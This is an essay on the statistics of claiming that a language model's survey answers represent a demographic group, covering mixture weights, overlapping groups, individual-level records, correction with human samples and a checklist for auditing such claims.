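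Suppose that 80% of liberals and 20% of conservatives say yes to one question. A blend of 60% liberals and 40% conservatives would give 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20, or 56%. On another question the groups are at 70% and 30%, so the blend would give 54%. A model at 56% and 54% passes the test. A model at 56% and 40% fails it, because the second answer requires a liberal weight of only 25%. With two groups, each question provides its own estimate of the liberal weight:

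*a* = (*T* − *C*) / (*L* − *C*)

These estimates will never agree exactly, and they are very unreliable on questions that the groups answer similarly. If 52% of liberals and 48% of conservatives say yes, moving the model's yes rate from 50% to 51% raises its estimated liberal weight from 50% to 75%.

### Related estimates in other fields

King and Lu (2008), in *Verbal Autopsy Methods with Multiple Causes of Death*, work on a problem of this form. Many countries have no reliable records of what people die of, so interviewers ask relatives about the dead person's symptoms. King and Lu use hospital records to find out how common each set of symptoms is for each cause of death, then look for the mixture of causes that would produce the symptoms reported in the community. The symptom profiles correspond to the group percentages, and the shares of deaths from each cause correspond to the weights.

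Earlier researchers estimated one cause at a time and lumped all the others together. King and Lu object that the "other" category contains a different mix of diseases in the hospital and in the community, so its symptoms differ too. Comparing liberals with "everyone else" has the same flaw. Suppose 80% of liberals, 50% of moderates and 20% of conservatives say yes. If everyone else is half moderates and half conservatives, 35% of them say yes. A model that says yes 50% of the time then appears to be one-third liberal (15 / 45), but a model that answered only as moderates do would also say yes 50% of the time.

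The closest attempt with language models is by Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* They had models from 2023 and 2024 rate how harmful various claims would be to certain groups, answering as a man, as a woman and from a neutral or average point of view. They then looked for a weighted average of the "man" and "woman" answers that would reproduce the neutral ones. Only 20% of 64 combinations of model, prompt and topic had a plausible weight, between 0 and 1. In the others, the neutral answers were more extreme than both the "man" and "woman" answers. Even the plausible weights could be imprecise. For GPT-3.5 on abortion, two of the prompts allowed any weight on the "man" answers from 0 to 85%.

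That study used the model's own imitations of men and women, so it tested whether the model was consistent with itself. Other researchers choose weights to build a population. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025) learns weights that make a set of personas reproduce people's answers, and *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) tries several sets of weights for ten versions of a model, each prompted with a different value. Nobody seems to have published weights estimated from a model's default answers and real survey percentages. But the problems with estimating weights this way follow from the equation, so invented numbers are enough to show them.

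### When moderates are in the middle

Suppose that moderates are midway between liberals and conservatives on every question. For instance, 50% of moderates choose an answer that 80% of liberals and 20% of conservatives choose. An all-moderate mixture then gives the same answers as one that is half liberal and half conservative. Asking more questions doesn't help distinguish the mixtures, because moving weight from moderates to the other two groups in equal parts doesn't change any of the answers.

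The claim that the mixture is 60% liberal and 40% conservative has the same problem. A mixture of 20% liberals and 80% moderates, with no conservatives, would give identical answers to every question. The answers do determine the liberal share minus the conservative share, which is 20 points in both mixtures. A researcher could therefore report that the mixture leans liberal by 20 points, but not what share of it is moderate.

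For the weights to be unique in general, the groups' answers must be linearly independent, meaning that no group's percentages equal a sum of multiples of the other groups' percentages. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) proves this for the related task of estimating how common each category is in a new dataset. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) assumes linear independence for the same reason.

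Real moderates won't be exactly in the middle, so there will usually be a unique answer on paper. It may still be worthless. Here are two questions on which moderates are slightly off the midpoint of 50%:

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 80% | 70% |
| Moderates | 52% | 49% |
| Conservatives | 20% | 30% |

A model at 52% and 49% must be all moderates. A model at 50% and 50% must be half liberal and half conservative, with no moderates. So a change of two points on one question and one point on the other takes the moderates' weight from 100% to zero. Solving the equations gives

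*b* = 1 + (2/7) × (*T*₁ − 52) − (3/7) × (*T*₂ − 49)

with *T*₁ and *T*₂ in percentage points. Each point on the first question is worth 29 points of weight, and each point on the second is worth 43. But even with 1,000 moderates in the survey, the standard error of their percentage on each question would be about 1.6 points.

Economists have the same difficulty with synthetic controls. To estimate what would have happened in California without its 1988 tobacco law, for example, they use a weighted average of other states that matches California's cigarette sales before the law. As with a mixture of groups, the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Zhang, Chung and Talebpour (2026), in *Graph-Regularized Synthetic Control for Stable Counterfactual Estimation under Donor Redundancy*, explain that when many of the available units resemble one another, very different weights fit almost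 equally well and a little noise can change them drastically. They add a penalty that pushes similar units towards similar weights. This makes the weights more stable, but they prove that it introduces a bias if similar units should have different weights. If moderates answered much like liberals, for example, the penalty would split the weight between the two groups even if the model resembled only one of them.

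Stable weights can also come from sampling error alone. If moderates are midway between liberals and conservatives on every question, and the survey reached the same number of people in each group, sampling error will still make the recorded percentages slightly off, so an ordinary least-squares fit will find a single best set of weights. For a model at the midpoint, these weights will be close to one-third for each group, because equal weights average out the most sampling error. This will happen whether the true mixture is all moderates or half liberals and half conservatives. With hundreds of questions, the estimate would hardly change from one survey sample to the next, so a confidence interval could be narrow but far from the true weights.

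A researcher can check for this by randomly splitting the respondents into two halves. If moderates differ from the midpoint in the same direction on the same questions in both halves, the differences are probably real. If they don't, the survey has no usable information about how many moderates are in the mixture.

Better questions help more than extra questions of the same kind. Suppose that 60% of liberals and 60% of conservatives think it matters a great deal which party wins an election, but only 30% of moderates do. An all-moderate mixture would give 30%, and an even mixture of liberals and conservatives would give 60%. A one-point error in the model's percentage would change the moderates' estimated weight by only about 3 points.

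### Weights that differ from question to question

A model might resemble liberals on climate change and conservatives on religion, in which case no single set of weights describes it. But if the weights can differ by question, one question usually leaves a range of possible weights for three groups. If liberals are at 80%, moderates at 50%, conservatives at 20% and the model at 50%, the liberal and conservative weights must be equal, so the liberal weight can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If the model were at 65%, the liberal weight would be between 0.5 and 0.75. Only a model at exactly 80% or 20% would have a unique set of weights. A second question would have its own range and wouldn't narrow the first, so the researcher would have the same problem as an analyst with the totals for only one county.

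Assuming the same weights on every question is stricter than the constancy assumption in ecological inference, which lets a group's behavior vary between areas as long as the variation is unrelated to the areas' make-up. Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015), in *Ecological fallacy and covariates*, point out that totals alone cannot test even this weaker assumption. The method of fitting Goodman's regression makes its errors uncorrelated with the make-up of the areas whether or not the assumption holds.

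A similar condition applies to mixture weights, and violating it can have a large effect. Suppose that a researcher compares a model with liberals and conservatives on 100 questions:

| | Gap between the groups | True liberal weight | Error of the fitted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions | 60 points | 90% | 7 points |
| 90 questions | 10 points | 30% | 5 points |

The average liberal weight is 36%, but least squares gives 78% because it counts each question in proportion to the square of the gap between the groups. The fitted mixture is off by only about 5 points on average, which might look like a good fit. With two groups, the researcher could find the problem by calculating a weight for each question. With three or more, a single yes-or-no question doesn't give unique weights, so the researcher would have to fit the mixture separately for each topic and compare the results.

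We have good reason to expect such differences. A fixed blend of 60% liberals and 40% conservatives is closer to liberals than to conservatives on every question where the two groups differ. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals overall but closest to conservatives on religion, so its answers can't have been a blend of this kind. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on "machine bias", which found that the groups a model favors vary arbitrarily between topics and between models.

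Current models show something similar. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. They measured how much of the variation in respondents' agreement with each model could be predicted from country of residence. Across the questions that every model answered, country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation, depending on the model. On the 21 questions about personal values, it explained much less for most of the models. This suggests that a list of countries would describe a model's answers better on some questions than on others, although the percentages aren't mixture weights.

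### Answers that no mixture can reproduce

If 80% of liberals, 50% of moderates and 20% of conservatives say yes, no mixture of them can exceed 80%. A model that says yes 95% of the time is outside that range, but a program that must return valid weights will still give it a weight of 100% liberal, with an error of 15 points. Quoting the weight without the error would make the model seem purely liberal, even though its answers don't match those of liberals.

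Cases like this are common because models often give the majority answer every time. Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77% of the questions it answered, compared with 15% for DeepSeek V4. When a model gives the same answer 100% of the time, a mixture of groups can match it only if at least one group is unanimous. Replacing the survey groups with the model's own imitations of them wouldn't solve this, because *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models consistently overestimate how common the main opinion is within a subgroup.

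A model's answers can also match no mixture of the groups even when some mixture could give each answer on its own. In the earlier table with moderates at 52% and 49%, a model at 60% on the first question and 40% on the second is well within the range of the three groups on both questions. But any mixture that gives 60% on the first question gives between 55% and 57% on the second, so no set of weights can reproduce both answers.

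Such a misfit proves that the list of groups is incomplete, the weights differ between questions, or the percentages contain errors. Moon (2025) applies the same reasoning to exam results from Rhode Island school districts in *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model*. She tested the assumption that students with the same traits had the same pass rate in every district. No set of pass rates could satisfy both this assumption and the published totals, so the assumption had to be false.

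A misfit doesn't prove that the model's answers differ from those of every possible human population. Santurkar and colleagues compute survey percentages as weighted sums, and people in the same group can have different weights. Suppose 80 of 100 liberals say yes. If each of them counts as 1.19 people (95 / 80) and each of the other 20 counts as 0.25 (5 / 20), the result is 95% yes. The model's 95% therefore matches a population of real liberals, although an unusual one.

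This kind of reweighting can reproduce any percentage on a single question, as long as somebody chose each answer, so a match is no evidence that the model represents those people. Matching several questions at once is a real test because it can fail. For example, if nobody in the survey said yes to both of two questions, no reweighting could put both at 95%, since at least 90% of the population would have to say yes to both. The researcher needs individual records to find out which combinations of answers occur.

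The estimated weights may be more definite when the groups fit the model's answers poorly. *Why Synthetic Control estimators are biased and what to do about it* (2021) repeats a result from the synthetic control literature that a target inside the range of possible blends can have infinitely many exact solutions, while a target outside it has one best approximation. *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design* (2021) also calls multiple solutions typical for targets inside the range. Multiple solutions will usually occur when there are many groups and few questions. In that case, finding a single set of weights may show only that no blend of the groups exactly matches the model's answers.

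### Overlapping groups

Surveys usually report the same respondents several times, by party, by age, by religion and so on. Suppose that a population consists of equal numbers of young liberals, older liberals, young conservatives and older conservatives, and that the shares who say yes to a question are 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. Liberals as a whole are then at 70%, conservatives at 30%, young people at 60% and older people at 40%. The weights for a model at 60% depend entirely on which groups the researcher puts on the list:

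| Groups on the list | Weights that give exactly 60% |
|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | 75% liberals, 25% conservatives |
| Young and older people | 100% young people |
| The four combinations | Many solutions, including 100% older liberals |

All three rows are correct, yet one describes the model as entirely young and another allows it to be entirely older. The liberal share also varies, with 75% in the first row but 50% in the second, because half of all young people are liberals.

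Putting party and age groups on one list makes the mixture harder to estimate. On any possible question, half the liberals' percentage plus half the conservatives' equals the percentage for the whole population, and so does half the young people's plus half the older people's. The four groups' percentages are therefore linearly dependent. If the mixture contains some of both parties, the researcher can move equal amounts of weight from the two parties to the two age groups without changing any answer. The same problem occurs whenever a list contains two complete ways of dividing the same people, as OpinionQA's list of 60 groups does.

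Wightman and colleagues found that country explained at least as much of the variation in agreement with the models as 15 social traits together, including education, income and religion. Country and the traits combined explained considerably more than either did alone. A researcher who listed only countries or only social groups could therefore find a pattern in the answers but would miss part of it.

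Using combined groups such as "young liberals" removes the overlap, but this requires individual records or detailed tables, and each combination has fewer respondents. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) simulates the views of combined groups. It estimates how common each combination is by treating the traits as independent, then uses a language model to filter out implausible combinations. That may be good enough for building a simulated population, but it can't show how real young liberals answered.

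### When the estimate is worth reporting

Mixture weights can be a reasonable summary if the groups don't overlap and the researcher chose them before seeing the model's answers. The groups should cover everyone in the survey, because if moderates are left out, answers typical of them are attributed to the other groups. Two suitable yes-or-no questions are enough in theory to estimate the weights of three groups, but in practice the researcher needs many more. The differences between groups must also vary across questions, with moderates sometimes siding with liberals, sometimes with conservatives and sometimes with neither. Questions with more than two options provide more information, as long as the mixture has to match how often each option is chosen and not just the average answer. A model that always picks the middle of a scale can have the same average as a group split between the two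 ends.

The weights should also predict answers that the researcher didn't use to estimate them. For example, weights estimated from questions on guns and immigration should predict answers on religion and health. Holding out whole topics is a stricter test than holding out random questions, since weights may differ more between topics than within them.

The prediction should also be more accurate than the national percentages, which are themselves a mixture that weights each group by its share of the population. Such a simple rule can be hard to beat. When Da Silva and colleagues had models answer as members of several hundred demographic groups, predicting the overall average for every group was at least as accurate in 157 of 164 tests. If a fitted mixture does no better than the national percentages on new questions, its weights shouldn't be taken as evidence that the model leans towards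 any group.

Each weight needs a range as well as a best estimate. Besides resampling respondents and questions, the researcher can find the lowest and highest value of each weight among the mixtures that fit nearly as well as the best one. For the 60–40 claim with moderates exactly in the middle, the moderates' weight could be anywhere from 0 to 80%, so the model's answers can't determine it.

A careful report of a successful case might read: "On 80 questions not used for fitting, a blend of 60% liberal and 40% conservative survey percentages came within 4 points of the model's answers on average, compared with 7 points for the national percentages. Liberal weights from 50% to 68% fitted about equally well." This wording describes how well a blend of survey percentages fits the model's answers, whereas "the model is 60% liberal" wrongly suggests that the model contains people, 60% of whom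 are liberal.

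## Using individual records and wording the claim

A blend of liberal and conservative percentages can fit a model's answers well without providing any information about individual liberals. A researcher needs individual records to find out whether a model combines opinions as liberals do, or can predict what a particular liberal will say. These records are often easy to get. Pew's American Trends Panel, the World Values Survey and the General Social Survey all release each person's answers. The US Census Bureau also releases individual records, but they contain traits such as age and education, not opinions.

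The usable sample can be much smaller than the full survey. The General Social Survey had 3,544 respondents in 2022, but Huang and Lee ended up with 340, mainly because only some respondents got the vaccine questions the study needed. Detailed profiles can also identify people. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) found that four demographic traits singled out 0.1% of respondents in Pew data, eight survey answers singled out 18%, and the traits and answers together singled out 90%. For a second survey, which had restricted records, they ran the models on their own computers.

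### Linked answers from one simulated respondent

The model has to answer all the questions as the same respondent, either in one session or with its earlier answers in the prompt. Wu and Xiao found that reversing the order of two questions can change the simulated population. Giving each simulated respondent the questions in a new random order is therefore safer, and Huang and colleagues do this when they generate whole questionnaires.

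Linking the answers doesn't guarantee that the relationships between them are right. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a Korean survey in which people rated 36 true and false claims about COVID-19. They checked whether people's ability to tell true claims from false ones was related to traits such as education and skepticism in the same way as in the survey. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the simulation scored 0.80 when the model rated the claims one at a time, but 0.56 when it rated all 36 together.

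The basic check is to compare the correlation between each pair of questions among real respondents with the same correlation among simulated ones. Comparing two random halves of the real respondents shows how much difference to expect from chance. For a set of related questions, Cronbach's alpha summarizes the correlations in one number. It is close to 1 if people who score high on one question tend to score high on the others, and 0 if answers to different questions are unrelated. Huang and colleagues used it on the European Social Survey to compare their method with a model trained on single questions. In countries that neither had trained on, the two matched the single-question percentages equally well, but the average error in alpha was 0.49 for the single-question model and 0.03 for theirs.

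When a survey has more than one question, the spread of opinion within a group also depends on how each person's answers are linked. Suppose that liberals split evenly on each of ten yes-or-no questions. If their answers are unrelated, the number of yes answers per person has a standard deviation of 1.6, and most people say yes between three and seven times. If half of them say yes to everything and the other half say no to everything, every question still splits evenly, but the standard deviation is 5.

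Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran two harder tests on the simulated employees from their 37 models. First, they trained a simple classifier to tell real questionnaires from simulated ones. For the median model, the classifier could pick the real questionnaire from a pair about 99% of the time. Second, they trained a statistical model on simulated employees and used it to predict real ones, but it did worse than predicting the average value for everyone. One sign of a simulated questionnaire was that the answers varied too little from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.79 scale points compared with 1.19 for real employees.

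### Predicting people who were not used to build the simulation

A claim about individuals needs a prediction for each person and a baseline that knows only the group's percentages. The simplest such baseline always predicts the group's most common answer. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, provide the most thorough example. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, and the participants then answered the General Social Survey, twice, two weeks apart. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from different kinds of information:

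| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using demographic traits, as most simulations do, improved on the baseline by only about one point. The simulated people were also rather generic. Those built from demographics agreed 75% of the time with a simulation that had no information about the person, but only 61% of the time with the actual person. Those built from interviews and survey answers agreed more with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%).

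A detailed self-report lets a model predict much more about someone than their group's percentages would. But in games played for real money, no type of prompt predicted people's choices better than the sample average did. I would not treat the 79.5% as a strict ceiling. Someone who says yes nine times out of ten repeats their earlier answer 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a model that always predicts yes for them is right 90% of the time.

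Group membership can add even less when the model already has examples of a person's behavior. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used 111,780 judgments by 5,002 people of whether online comments were toxic. The baseline was a language model with a separate output layer for each person, trained on that person's own judgments. A second version added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. A third version kept these layers but shuffled people between the groups, so it had no real information about membership.

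The three versions performed almost identically. On a 100-point accuracy measure that weights toxic and non-toxic judgments equally, they scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 for women and 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 for men. Adding real groups made no statistically significant difference. Orlikowski and colleagues connect this to Robinson's fallacy. But the model could learn from most of the roughly 22 judgments each person had supplied, so the result doesn't show that group membership is useless when nothing else is known about someone.

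In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 on 2,614 people's judgments of qualities such as offensiveness and politeness. Including each person's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people whose other judgments were in the training data, but made almost no difference for new people. Most of the improvement was for people with a unique combination of traits, which suggests that the model was using the traits to identify individuals. A test that uses new questions but the same people can therefore make demographics look more informative than they are.

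Wang and colleagues used a different control, which also works for models not trained on the survey. They gave each model eight of a respondent's earlier answers, along with either that respondent's demographic profile or a randomly chosen person's. The correct profile added little to the accuracy of individual predictions. It did improve comparisons between groups, but mostly because the models relied more on the profile than on the person's earlier answers. When the researchers took the answers given with random profiles and grouped them by those profiles, the differences between groups were larger than when they grouped them by the respondents' real demographics. A simulation can therefore reproduce a known gap between Democrats and Republicans while capturing little about the individuals in either party.

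Even with the correct profiles, the models preserved group differences in savings and debts but often shrank or reversed differences in attitudes toward government and inequality. Da Silva and colleagues found a similar problem among the several hundred demographic groups they simulated. Median accuracy was 0.83 out of 1, but the median score for how well the simulations reproduced which groups resembled one another was only 0.06.

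### Why better individual predictions can worsen the distribution

In the earlier example of a group in which 60% say yes, always predicting yes is the most accurate choice for individuals but gives the wrong distribution. Extra information reduces this conflict without removing it. Say that half the group is religious and 90% of religious members say yes, compared with 30% of the others:

| What the model knows | How it picks an answer | Correct predictions | Share predicted to say yes |
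|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group's percentages | The likelier answer | 60% | 100% |
| Only the group's percentages | At random, with the right odds | 52% | 60% |
| Who is religious | The likelier answer | 80% | 50% |
| Who is religious | At random, with the right odds | 70% | 60% |

Picking each person's more likely answer is always at least as accurate for individuals as picking at random with the correct probabilities, but the random picks reproduce the group's percentages. The two methods would give the same answers only if the available information determined everyone's answer.

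The conflict comes from forcing each prediction into a single answer. If the model outputs a probability instead, a researcher can use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability of yes and the actual answer, counted as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. Predicting 100% for everyone scores 0.40, and predicting 60% for everyone scores 0.24. Predicting 90% for religious members and 30% for the others scores 0.15, and these probabilities also average to the correct 60%. Wang and colleagues scored their individual predictions with a version of this measure.

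Huang and Lee found that a change of prompt can raise a model's agreement with individuals while moving its overall distribution of answers further from the human one. They tested six prompts, which combined three positions for party identification with a casual or formal style. Across both vaccine questions and all three models, changing the prompt raised agreement with individuals in 23 of 24 comparisons, but only seven of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The effects on the overall distribution depended on the model. For confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, the formal style brought the distributions of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash closer to the human one. Averaged over the three positions, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement by 0.046 but moved its distribution 0.036 further away, on a scale where the maximum is 2.

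Part of the explanation is their measure of agreement, weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (mean squared error) / (mean squared error expected if predictions and answers were unrelated)

The denominator grows when the predictions are more spread out. If the two errors are 0.60 and 1.00, kappa is 0.40. If a new prompt raises them to 0.66 and 1.20, kappa rises to 0.45 even though the predictions have become less accurate. This happened in eight of the 23 increases, including the average gain for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A report of higher kappa should therefore also include the size of the errors.

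Improving individual accuracy doesn't always conflict with getting the percentages right. On vaccine safety, putting party first in a formal prompt improved the distribution for all three models. The harmful effect was small and appeared in one model on one question, but it persisted through two rewordings of the formal prompt. Researchers therefore can't assume that a prompt chosen for individual accuracy will also give the right percentages.

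Park and colleagues found that a simulation can predict individuals well and still distort the population. Their most detailed prompts roughly halved most of the distortions they measured. Even so, the average strength of the correlation between pairs of survey questions was 0.21 in the simulation and 0.12 among the participants, and the simulated answers still varied less than the real ones.

### Correcting a simulation with human answers

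If the aim is to estimate a population's views, a small human sample can correct a simulation. The researcher asks some real people the question, has the model predict the answers of those same people, and uses the comparison to adjust the model's prediction for everyone else:

estimate = human average + λ × (model's average for everyone else − model's average for the people asked)

Suppose a model predicts that 70% of a large population would say yes. Of 100 people asked, 55% say yes, but the model predicted 68% for them. With λ = 1, the estimate is 55 + (70 − 68) = 57%. With λ = 0.3, which gives the model less influence, it is 55 + 0.3 × (70 − 68) = 55.6%.

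Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this on two Pew questions and a survey of daily calorie intake, simulating answers in four ways with GPT-4o mini and three small open models. Before correction, the estimated averages were off by 35% to 86% of the true value, depending on the method. After correction with 100 human answers and a λ chosen to reduce random error, they were off by about 3% to 5%.

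The estimates relied mostly on the human answers. The chosen λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, and adding the simulation typically helped only as much as recruiting 1% to 7% more human respondents, or 14% in the best case. The gain depends on how well the model predicts people's answers, so more accurate models could contribute more.

Correction can also make estimates less accurate. Choi and colleagues used a human sample of 74 people to correct several simulations of the COVID-19 survey, where the average rating of false claims was 2.04 on a four-point scale. Correction brought one estimate closer to that average, from 1.77 to 2.12, but moved another further away, from 2.02 to 2.11. In the calorie survey, Krsteski and colleagues applied a single correction to the whole population. Errors fell for six of the seven subgroups they reported but rose for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. Checking a claim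 about a subgroup therefore requires enough human answers from that subgroup.

The formula corrects the population estimate but doesn't change the simulated people. The four methods' estimates for individuals were still off by an average of 815 to 1,418 calories a day, compared with a mean intake of 1,766. So a corrected estimate that matches liberals' percentages is good evidence about liberals, but not evidence that the model answers like them.

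### What to report when only totals exist

When no survey covers the group and the researcher has only area totals, a useful report gives the bounds, the assumption that narrows them, and how badly that assumption would have to fail to change the conclusion. McCartan and Kuriwaki strongly recommend making this last check routine.

In the earlier example of two areas with 80 group members and 120 other people, the totals put the group's support between 12.5% and 87.5%. A model that answers yes 60% of the time could therefore match the group exactly or differ from it by as much as 47.5 points. If the constancy assumption holds, support is 70% in the group and 20% among everyone else, so the model is 10 points below the group and 40 points above everyone else.

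Now suppose that constancy fails, and support within both the group and the rest of the population rises with the group's share of an area:

| Rise in support for each 10-point rise in the group's share | Group's support | Everyone else's support | Model's distance from the group | Model's distance from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (constancy) | 70% | 20% | 10 points | 40 points |
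| 2 points | 60% | 27% | 0 points | 33 points |
| 4 points | 50% | 33% | 10 points | 27 points |
| 6 points | 40% | 40% | 20 points | 20 points |

The claim that the model is less supportive than the group fails once the rise reaches 2 points, while the claim that the model is closer to the group than to everyone else holds until the rise reaches 6 points. A researcher could reasonably report only the second claim.

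Assumptions about direction alone, like those in *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025), can also support the second claim. The monotone bounds for this example were 45% to 70% for the group and 20% to 37% for everyone else, so the model must be closer to the group. But when Moon assumed only directions for Rhode Island exam results, the very wide bounds on gaps in pass rates narrowed only slightly.

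### Auditing "this model represents liberals"

The sentence doesn't specify which model version, which liberals or which questions it covers, and it could refer to several kinds of resemblance. The sentence would have been wrong about religion even for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which leaned liberal overall.

Someone might rewrite the sentence for a current model as follows (the results are invented). "Liberals" means US adults who described themselves as liberal in a 2026 Pew survey, and the report would give the model's version and the prompts alongside the sentence.

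| Evidence | What the researcher can write |
|---|---|
| Liberals' percentages for each question | "On 40 questions about guns and climate, the model's percentages were 6 points from liberals' on average. Two random halves of the liberals differed by 3 points." |
| The same for conservatives | "On these questions, the model was 5 points closer to liberals than to conservatives (95% interval: 2 to 8). Reversing its answers reversed the ranking." |
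| Liberals' linked answers | "When the model answered all 40 questions as each of 500 simulated liberals, the correlations between its answers were off by 0.12 on average. Two samples of real liberals differed by 0.05." |
| Each liberal's total across the questions | "The number of yes answers per person had a standard deviation of 3.9 among simulated liberals and 5.6 among real ones." |
| Answers of 300 held-out liberals, asked twice | "From a liberal's age, education and religion, the model predicted 64% of answers correctly. Always choosing liberals' most common answer was right 62% of the time, and liberals repeated their own answers 80% of the time." |

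All five sentences could be true of one model. Its answers on these topics would be fairly close to those of liberals, and closer to theirs than to those of conservatives. But the liberals it simulated would be too alike, and it would predict a particular liberal's answers little better than the group's percentages already do. None of these comparisons would show where the views in the model's answers came from.

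A reviewer can check most such claims with a few questions:

- Does the claim name the model version, the prompt, the survey and its year, the group and the topics?
- Is the model closer to the group than an even spread of answers or the national percentages would be?
- For a claim about how opinions go together, did the researchers link the answers of both the people and the model?
- For a claim about individuals, did they hold out whole people and compare the model with the group's most common answer?
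- Do the predictions get worse when each person receives someone else's profile?
- Does the report give both the accuracy for individuals and the fit to the overall distribution?
- If the researchers used human answers to correct the results, is the claim about the population or about the model?
- If the group's percentages are estimates from area totals, what are the bounds, and how large a failure of the assumption would overturn the conclusion?
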